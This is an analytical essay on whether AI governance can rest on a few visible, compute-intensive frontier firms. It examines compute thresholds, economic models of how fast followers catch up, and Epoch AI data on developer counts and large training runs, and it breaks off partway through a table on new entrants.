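# How well the picture of a few visible frontier AI firms has held up

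## What the picture claimed and why governance was built on it

AI governance covers the laws, norms, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. From the late 2010s, much of the work on it assumed that a small number of identifiable firms with very large computing budgets would build the most advanced systems. On this few-firms picture, a regulator can watch a short list of companies, and those companies can address most of the danger through promises to one another. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) named a version of this picture "Big Compute", in which powerful models are hard to replicate, widely known, and trained and run on large clusters of chips that outsiders can track.

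### Training, compute and weights

A large language model consists of a program and a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. The program uses the weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. A computer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across a large share of the public internet. Developers usually follow this with shorter rounds of training, for instance on human ratings of the model's answers. Running the finished model is called inference.

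Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It grows with the number of weights, the amount of text and the number of passes over that text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and the paper assumes that a training run gets 30% of that and that a chip rents for about $5.60 an hour. On these assumptions, the run would need about 19 million chip-hours, or ten thousand chips for eleven weeks, and would cost roughly $100 million. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would cost about five times as much at the same rates.

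Running a single copy of a model costs far less than training it and takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Who holds the weights therefore matters a great deal, because the holder can run the model without having paid to train it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service or a partner's.

### From a trend line to a short list of companies

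OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Within two months of OpenAI's paper, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable. Longer data series showed slower growth. Sastry and colleagues put the doubling time at about six months, which is still much faster than the two to two and a half years that chips take to double the computation they deliver per dollar. On those figures, developers must roughly triple their spending on the largest runs every year. Few organisations can do that for long, so the trend pointed to an industry with only a few firms at the frontier.

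Two months before OpenAI published its numbers, Hwang (2018) argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware affects who controls machine learning, who benefits from it and who takes part in governing it, as well as how fast it progresses. He complained that reports on AI and society, such as the White House's 2016 report, mentioned faster chips as a cause of recent progress but didn't discuss them further. Governments already treated semiconductor supply chains as a matter of national security, and he saw hardware as a possible policy lever.

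Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, also from 2018, defines AI governance, as Kembery quotes it, to include policies, norms, laws and institutions, along with the aspiration that these lead to good decisions. This definition covers companies' internal rules as well as statutes, and those rules are very important if only a few companies matter.

Some older writing about AI risk expected instead that a small, perhaps obscure team would find the decisive algorithm and build advanced AI on hardware anyone could buy. A regulator would struggle to spot such a team, since neither its chip orders nor its electricity bill would stand out.

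By 2023 there was a regulatory programme based on the few-firms picture. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for developers of "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Some of its co-authors preferred to define the frontier by capability alone. Under that definition, which is easier to use for counting, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability anyone has reached.

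Belfield (2024) stated the picture most explicitly a year later, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He wrote that frontier development depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", so international governance can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He thought this position was better than the one nuclear inspectors face, because between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

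### Why compute looked like the thing to govern

In most industries the law regulates what people do with a product. Sastry and colleagues thought this would fall short for the most severe risks from AI. A copy of a model runs on modest hardware, and people can share or steal the weights, so no authority could find every use of a dangerous model. It would have to act while a developer is still building the model. Development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and they argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern.

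Computing power is detectable, because a leading training cluster has tens of thousands of chips, draws up to dozens of megawatts and sits in a building the size of several football fields. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it and two parties cannot use the same computing power at the same time, whereas anybody can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable in a way that talent is not, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

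These properties of chips do not carry over to the models trained on them. On the same scale, Sastry and colleagues rated a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. They also noted that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside it, and that most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. A government that relies on compute therefore has the most control before and during training, and loses much of it once the weights exist.

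### Five claims that can fail separately

The few-firms picture combines five claims that are easily confused. Each needs its own test because one can be true without the others. For example, a famous developer can still give its model weights away.

1. Developers are few. The texts do not agree on how few. Sastry and colleagues speak of "tens of organizations" at the frontier and Belfield of five to ten companies worldwide, while Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten in the United States alone. A long or steadily lengthening list of organisations with models near the frontier would count against the claim. A crowd of developers well behind the frontier would not.

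2. They are visible. In a weak form this means that outsiders know who the developers are, and a near-frontier model from a company nobody was watching would tell against it. In a strong form it means that outsiders know about a large training run before the launch. The strong form was never simply a fact about the industry: before the 2023 executive order, according to Sastry and colleagues, the US government typically learned of advanced new models from the public announcement.

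3. Large compute is required. The evidence to look for is a model near the current frontier that somebody trained with a small fraction of the usual compute. It is no refutation that last year's capability gets cheaper, because everyone expected that. Algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given performance, rises all the time. A different kind of counterevidence would be large gains from something other than training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, which does better on many tasks when it gets more computing time to work on an answer.

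4. Followers arrive late enough to leave time to act. The lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of capability and a follower's model reaching it. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, and that DeepMind had its Gopher model about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Whether seven months is enough depends on what has to happen in them. It might do for testing a model and patching the software flaws it can find; it is very short for passing a law. The claim fails if the lag is shorter than the response it is supposed to make room for.

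5. Developers keep control of their models. Kembery gives the commercial logic: a company that has spent a fortune on training would be ruining itself if it published the result. Open-weight releases near the frontier would count against this, and so would theft or leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a harder case because the weights never leave the building. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT made this way in March 2023, though Anderljung and colleagues add that later research found such imitations weaker than the original.

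### Which policy depends on which claim

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It depends most directly on the third claim. Belfield explains that governments would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but people often discover these only after training or even after release. A developer can state the size of a run in advance, so the threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability. He also expected the burden to be light because only a few companies would be capable of frontier runs, each only once or twice a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that a threshold would miss any dangerous models trained with less compute, and that a fixed threshold would cover far too many models as compute got cheaper. They proposed selecting firms instead, for example by their annual spending on AI research. This approach still requires the firms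 to be few and identifiable, though it no longer requires training compute to track capability.

Agreements among the leading companies depend above all on there being few companies that can build frontier models. A promise to test a model before release, or to hold it back, restrains only the companies that make it, so it is most effective when nearly every company capable of building such a model has signed. These agreements also depend on how far behind the other companies are. If a rival outside the agreement is three months behind, a company can hold back its model for about three months before its restraint stops protecting anyone.

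Export controls on chips depend on compute and delay together. Withholding chips hurts a rival developer only if it cannot do without them, and the benefit is then extra time. Limits on releasing weights depend on the fifth claim. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers could hold back the weights of a dangerous model until safe deployment is feasible, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the affected company has a patch ready. A developer can withdraw or restrict a closed model after launch, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Holding back weights achieves little if thieves take them anyway, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

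The people who based governance proposals on this picture knew that it might not last. Anderljung and colleagues listed this among their uncertainties, writing that if frontier models could be developed with "resources available to millions of actors rather than a handful", governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. Belfield said that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if returns to scale ended or algorithms improved sharply.

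Sastry and colleagues examined this problem in the most depth. They wrote that better algorithms and cheaper chips make any given level of capability easier to reach each year, and that spreading one training run over many smaller sites could make it harder to detect. But they argued that the frontier advances too, so as long as more compute keeps producing more capability, a small number of developers will probably own the best models, even as last year's best becomes common. This argument works well for dangers that exist only at the frontier. A danger that begins at a fixed level of capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, will sooner or later come within reach of many more developers, and the lag between the frontier and those developers determines how long everyone else has to prepare.

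## What economic models of training cost predict

The time everyone else has to prepare depends on how quickly training gets cheaper and how quickly the leading firms raise their spending. Since 2023, economists and AI researchers have put both rates into simple models. Some predict that the leaders will stay ahead, and others that their advantage will fade. Much of the disagreement arises because the models measure that advantage in different units.

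### Cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to chips that deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer operations. In their notation, a developer spends a sum i, which buys f_h(i) operations on the available hardware, and the algorithms turn those operations into performance, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model every year.

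This progress lowers the spending needed to reach any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. It also raises the performance developers can get from any given level of spending, which they call the performance effect. The same progress therefore brings last year's models within followers' reach and gives the leaders better ones.

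They illustrate this with three developers and a hypothetical "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. At first nobody can train a model that has it. One round of efficiency gains lets a large investor train one, a second lets a company with a moderate budget do so, and a third lets an individual do so. By then the large investor is training models that perform far above that level. Sastry and colleagues relied on the same reasoning.

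In the basic version of their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Spending on AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, which widens the gap between the leaders and other developers. Methods that leaders keep secret also widen it. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Released weights and theft narrow the gap by letting developers use models they didn't train.

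A ceiling on useful performance also helps followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them little since. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, only the access effect matters. The exception is direct competition, such as algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, where a tiny advantage can still bring most of the reward.

On this basis Pilz and colleagues concluded that oversight of the largest compute users can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Those developers will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, and before it spreads they could use their better models for defence, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. This may not work in biology, where even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. They also noted an exception to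 the need for large compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Their curves are purely illustrative, so the model predicts that the largest developers will usually reach a capability first, but not how long it will take to spread.

### How a fixed budget could catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with that budget, but the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. For both, better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute can do by 2.8 a year, and better hardware multiplies the compute per dollar by 1.4. Effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows about fourfold a year for the meek developer and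 fourteenfold for the leader.

The paper measures performance by loss, which says how badly a model predicts the next token; lower is better. It uses a published scaling law, an empirical formula that links loss to training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. Ten times more compute cuts the first term, which is the rest of the loss, by just 30%. At the assumed growth rates, that term falls by about 19% a year for the meek developer and 34% for the leader. The leader soon has little loss left to remove and gains almost nothing from further spending, while the meek developer keeps improving.

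With the paper's values in its formula, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the other firm. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, and the gap has fallen to about 0.09. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With an earlier law, which has an exponent of 0.057, the gap still rises and then shrinks, but it peaks after about ten years.

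Because loss matters only if it tracks something people care about, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve between loss and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They found the same rise and fall in the leader's advantage, which lasted longer when a task needed several correct answers in a row. They also modelled people who only run models that others have trained. For them the gap closed much faster, because the price of running a model of given quality had been falling at least ninefold a year. In real-world data, the scores of models within a fixed price range moved closer to the best available. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

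Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute may not stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous, because developers need large amounts of compute to reach a capability first but gradually stop needing so much to match it. They describe a "governance window" during which a few large developers are well ahead and rules can target them. Trusted organisations can use this time to learn how to handle powerful models, though the same lead lets a small group accumulate power. Afterwards, governments would need far more monitoring capacity, or would have to regulate other things such as data, algorithms and new research results.

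Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that their argument assumes models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models on data that other models generate and by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. Neither method obviously limits models to human performance. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their result holds for these methods, and they thought it could fail in contests where each side looks for situations the other handles badly.

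### Whether the gap closes depends on the measure

A year later three of the same researchers and two colleagues showed that the choice of measure does much of the work. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write performance as a function P(C) of effective compute. From a common starting point C0, a follower's compute grows a-fold a year and a leader's grows faster, b-fold. After t years the gap between them is

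P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0)

If the gap between leader and follower goes to zero for every such pair of growth rates, they call the measure "meek"; otherwise it is "mighty". Every measure with an upper limit is meek if it changes smoothly and more compute never makes it worse, because the leader gets close to the limit first and the follower eventually does too.

Apart from some irregular cases, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. If performance rises with log C, the leader gains a fixed amount on the follower every year and the gap grows forever, whereas if it rises with log log C, the gap settles at a constant. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly, from about 3.8 to 4.1 when compute rises a millionfold from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. Very few useful measures without an upper limit will grow more slowly than that,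 so in practice whether a measure is meek depends on whether it has a ceiling.

This is harder to settle than it looks, because the same ability often has one measure of each kind.

| Ability | Measure with a ceiling, where the gap closes | Measure without one, where the gap persists |
|---|---|---|
| Answering test questions | Share of answers that are correct | "Nines" of reliability: 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on |
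| Playing a game without draws | Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Strength rating, where twice the rating means twice the odds of winning |
| Finishing long tasks | Error rate per step | Length of task the model completes half the time |
| Avoiding misbehaviour | Share of test cases with bad behaviour | Expected harm, if each lapse does more damage as models improve |

The third row is easy to check. Suppose a task consists of many steps and any error ruins it. A model that fails on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that fails on 0.1% has the same chance of completing about 690. A difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore lets the second model do tasks ten times as long.

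Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They start a leader and a fixed-budget developer at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and assume the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. Their constants imply that by the start of 2030 the leader succeeds on 99% of one-hour tasks and the fixed-budget developer on 86%. That gap is modest and shrinking, but the leader's horizon is then over 300 hours and the fixed-budget developer's about eight. The paper presents these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

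The right measure depends on the danger. If a model does most of its damage once it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the test is whether it can do that, and cheap models eventually will. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that in such cases, restricting a rival's compute can only delay the rival. If the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit or how fast it adapts to a defender, the leaders may keep their advantage, as might a country that denies chips to others.

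The fourth claim of the few-firms picture, that followers arrive late enough to leave time to act, should be tested by the lag in time rather than the gap in performance, because test scores can converge while the lag keeps growing. In the METR example, the fixed-budget developer progresses at about 0.55 times the leader's speed, so it falls more than five months further behind every year. If the leader reaches a capability four years after the common start, the other developer reaches it after about 7.3 years.

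### Fixed costs and the number of firms

These models take each developer's budget as given. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) asked how many developers the market could support. A developer pays for training once, regardless of how many customers it has, and answering one more query costs very little, so the average cost per query falls as use grows. A $100 million training run adds ten cents to the cost of each query if the model answers a billion queries, and one cent if it answers ten billion. A newcomer with few customers has to charge more than the incumbent or lose money.

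In the extreme case, called a natural monopoly, one producer could serve everybody most cheaply, since a second would have to pay again to train a model that does the same job. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, particularly because one model can serve many industries and because the best researchers and chips are scarce. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where the necessary chips and know-how are less scarce. This gives an economic reason for the first claim, that there are few developers at the frontier, and is compatible with many developers behind it.

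Korinek and Vipra's own revision, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), describes a very different market. GPT-4 was clearly ahead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose between two anonymous answers. The top model, from OpenAI, had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

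They also thought pricing was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economies of scale now "may create" concentration in the future.

I don't think this refutes the fixed-cost argument.

The access effect would lead to results like sixteen developers overtaking a model from March 2023, but this doesn't show how many developers can afford to train the next frontier models. If prices stay near running cost, they leave nothing to pay for training, so developers without rich backers or another source of income will eventually drop out. This argument doesn't establish when that will happen or how many developers will remain. The number matters because four or five close rivals would be much harder to coordinate than one monopolist.

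### From a budget gap to a lag in years

A rough calculation, original and in round numbers, turns a difference in budgets into a lag. Suppose the follower's budget is r times smaller than the leader's. The cost of any given performance falls e-fold a year (e is just a factor here, not the mathematical constant), and both budgets grow g-fold a year. The follower's effective compute then grows by a factor of e × g every year, and it has to grow r-fold to reach the leader's present level. This takes

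lag = ln r / (ln e + ln g) years

With a tenfold budget gap and e = g = 3, the lag is 2.30 / 2.20, or just over a year. These growth rates are realistic. Together they imply that effective training compute grows ninefold a year, and Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk by Korinek, puts that growth at tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues' fourteenfold growth would shorten the lag to about ten and a half months. The lag depends on the logarithm of the budget gap, so a hundredfold gap only doubles the lag, to about two years.

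Some benchmark comparisons find lags of only a few months. A tenfold budget gap would produce a four-month lag only if e × g were about 1,000, far above any of these estimates. There are three possible explanations for this discrepancy.

- Followers copy. They may train on a leader's outputs, start from released weights or hire its staff, and so avoid paying for part of what the leader paid for.
- The true compute gap is smaller than it seems. With e × g at nine, a four-month lag corresponds to a follower with about half the leader's compute.
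- The measured lag is too short, for instance because the benchmarks miss what the leading models do better.

It matters which of these explanations is right. Withholding chips would do little to slow a follower that mostly copies the leader, but much more to slow one that trains with half the leader's compute. If the benchmarks are wrong, there is more time than they suggest before followers catch up.

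### Where the assumptions give way

The formula assumes that every developer gets the same efficiency gains, and there is good evidence against that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which a better algorithm does nothing for a developer that lacks the compute to use it. In that case, a small follower gains less each year than the formula assumes and arrives later. The paper adds that researchers whose compute stays limited might develop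 methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Efficiency gains (e) also depend on spending growth (g), because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that compute for experiments is the main limit on algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in spending also slows efficiency gains. If g fell to 1.5 and e fell to 2 as a result, the two declines together would double the lag behind a leader with ten times the budget to 2.1 years.

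Followers also learn from the leader, which makes "lag" ambiguous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own work and what it learns from the leader. It separates the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could stop and still be ahead). The two are equal in the formula only because both budgets grow at the same rate. If costs kept falling threefold a year, a follower with a flat budget and a calendar lag of one year would need about two years to reach a leader that stopped. The catch-up time is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to hold back a model.

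No model of this kind can determine at what level of performance a capability becomes dangerous, or who will decide to spend the money. The models also don't cover whether outsiders would notice a large training run, and they treat the release or theft of weights as an external event, although one such event can cut the lag to zero overnight.

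## Counts of developers, large training runs and computing power

Belfield expected five to ten frontier companies worldwide, while Sastry and colleagues wrote of tens of organisations. Both could be right, because the number depends on how close to the frontier a developer has to be and whether closeness is measured by capability, training compute or money. Most of the data on all three comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

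### Three companies have held the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI describes it, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one measure of general capability. Epoch uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that were never given the same tests. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

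Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this step had improved by 6 points a year.

From March 2023 to 1 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google always had the top score. The periods below are based on the scores and release dates in Epoch's table.

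| Company | Periods with the top ECI score | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024; April to June 2024; September 2024 to March 2025; April to November 2025; December 2025 to June 2026 | 81% |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024; June to September 2024; from June 2026 | 16% |
| Google | March to April 2025; November to December 2025 | 3% |

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The Decoder takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. Epoch's table has the same 17 changes, but in eight of them OpenAI overtook its own model, so the lead moved to another company only nine times in three and a half years.

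Some of those nine changes were by very small margins. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while Epoch's 90% confidence intervals are often about five points wide. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record in July 2025, so a slightly different set of benchmarks could have put a fourth company on the list.

By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174, according to Globaia, which counts twelve changes in which company held the record since GPT-4. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models, which can reorder close results, so the two counts may differ. Epoch's September trend line projected about 168 for mid-November, with 174 at the upper edge of its 90% range.

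### The group behind the leaders

A company can matter for governance without ever holding the record. To count the developers close behind, it helps to express the distance in terms of progress. Half a year of progress was about 3 points at the pace before September 2024 and has been about 7 points since. Taking each developer's best model in Epoch's table gives these counts:

| Date | Best score | Developers within half a year's progress | Developers within a year's progress |
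|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | 130.0 (Anthropic) | 5 | 7 |
| 1 September 2025 | 150.0 (OpenAI) | 5 | 7 |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 (Anthropic) | 6 | 10 |

The closer group has grown only from five developers to six, though its membership has changed. In 2024 it consisted of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. A year later xAI and the Chinese company Alibaba had replaced Meta and Mistral, and in 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot joined. The wider group lost no members, added Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and the American start-up Thinking Machines, and regained Meta.

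These counts depend on the cut-off. In September 2026 only OpenAI was within one point of Anthropic. Extending the distance from seven points to eight adds Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, raising the count from six companies to eight. If the distance were seven points in every year, the 2024 count would be seven, so the close group would seem to have shrunk slightly since then.

These counts are also minimums, because the index covers only the models Epoch has scored. Its September table has nothing from ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi or Meituan, all of which build their own models. One or two of them might belong in the wider group. Even so, the capability data fit Belfield's five to ten companies much better than "tens of organizations".

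### Training runs above a fixed size

Training compute gives a clearer cutoff for counting developers, but the data are worse. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, about half of what GPT-4 used. Twelve developers made them. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which together is 19 of the 33. The other nine developers were Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Z.ai, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

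Epoch built the list by reviewing recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware. It then searched leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models for other developers whose results suggested a training run of that size. It counted each base model once, no matter how many variants people had made from it. Another 22 models probably fell below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out.

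Epoch estimates compute in several ways. If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute directly. It can also work from the number of chips and the length of the run. When neither is public, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

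Epoch tested this method by hiding the true figures for several models, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch puts Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP each, so an error that large could move either below the threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure because DeepSeek used its compute more efficiently than the curve implies.

Compute figures inferred from a model's capability are poor evidence on whether frontier capability requires large compute, because the method assumes the two are closely linked. It will overstate the compute of any developer that has found a way to reach the same capability with less.

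Epoch grades nine of its 33 training compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. All ten speculative estimates are for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and none of the high-precision ones are. So the public data are weakest for the companies that the few-firms picture mainly describes.

A list based on compute also differs from one based on capability. Seven developers were within a year's progress of the record in September 2025, but only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are among the twelve, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are missing. In its model table, Epoch AI puts the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half the cut-off. Aramco, an oil company, made the list by compute but has no model in the ECI table. A regulator relying only on this cut-off would therefore have included Aramco and missed DeepSeek.

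A lower threshold for training compute includes many more models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with 94 more that had probably passed that threshold. More than half of the known models at this scale came from the United States and a quarter from China, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

### Forecasts for a fixed line and a moving one

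xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

The forecast first projects each year's largest training run from spending, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then distributes the year's other models below that maximum in the same proportions as in the past, adjusts for how many are likely to cluster near the top, and counts those above the threshold. It covers only "notable" models, such as highly cited, widely used or record-setting ones, and excludes later versions built on the same base model.

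Epoch also ran a conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, and an aggressive one with a boom shared by many developers.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

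The last column is relevant to the claim that there are few developers. In the median scenario, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, so by 2030 the largest would be several thousand times the size of a 10^26 run. Most of the 235 models would be far behind the frontier. Only 11 new models that year would use at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest run, and they might come from fewer than 11 developers, since one company can release several.

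Only the aggressive scenario, with 56 near-frontier models in a single year, would contradict the picture of a few frontier firms. It assumes that near-frontier models remain 18% of a fast-growing total, which the historical record only partly supports. The number of near-frontier models rose rapidly between 2019 and 2024, but it has grown by just 11% a year since 2010, and Epoch calls the trend weak.

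Nobody can check the forecast for 2027 against public data, because Epoch's table has no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. Their developers publish too little to calculate it, and Epoch doesn't infer it from reasoning models' scores, because those also depend on how much computing the model does while answering. Even for 2025, Epoch labels its estimates for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) speculative. The table does give a figure of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The data for 2026 thus tilt towards open models trained with less compute, and their average would be a badly misleading guide to the frontier.

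### Who has the computing power

AI developers need compute for experiments and for serving customers as well as for large training runs, and they spend most of their compute budget on experiments. Total spending on compute is therefore a better guide to a developer's capacity than the size of its largest training run.

Measured by computing power, the industry is very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and the Shanghai company MiniMax combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and attributes the gap to Nvidia's chips and the export controls that keep them from Chinese buyers.

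The large American cloud providers are paying for much of the construction. Epoch describes their data-centre programme as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks. It expects frontier developers to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. In a newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) reported that Microsoft's Fairwater site will use more power than Los Angeles, and that companies can build a one-gigawatt data centre in two years or less.

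If spending on the hardware for the largest training run keeps tripling every year, as in Epoch's median scenario, the largest cluster will cost $200 billion in 2030. Epoch scaled back an earlier version of this scenario, which assumed even more investment, because it implied an unreasonably high total power demand for 2030. In the conservative scenario, the largest cluster costs $30 billion, and just one or two developers can sustain that spending. A slowdown in investment would therefore not necessarily let more companies reach the frontier.

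These figures support the first claim more strongly than the benchmark scores do. But they also raise a problem for it, because Z.ai has a small fraction of Anthropic's compute and still had a model within a year's progress of the record in September 2026. If companies with so little compute can stay that close, counting the owners of large clusters will miss some of the developers that matter.

### New entrants

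Korinek and Vipra cited xAI as a sign that any company willing to spend enough could enter the field. The table gives the distance from the ECI record for xAI and four other developers that entered or re-entered the field.

| Developer | Smallest distance from the record at release | Distance on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.6 points (Grok 4, July 2025) | 6.3 |
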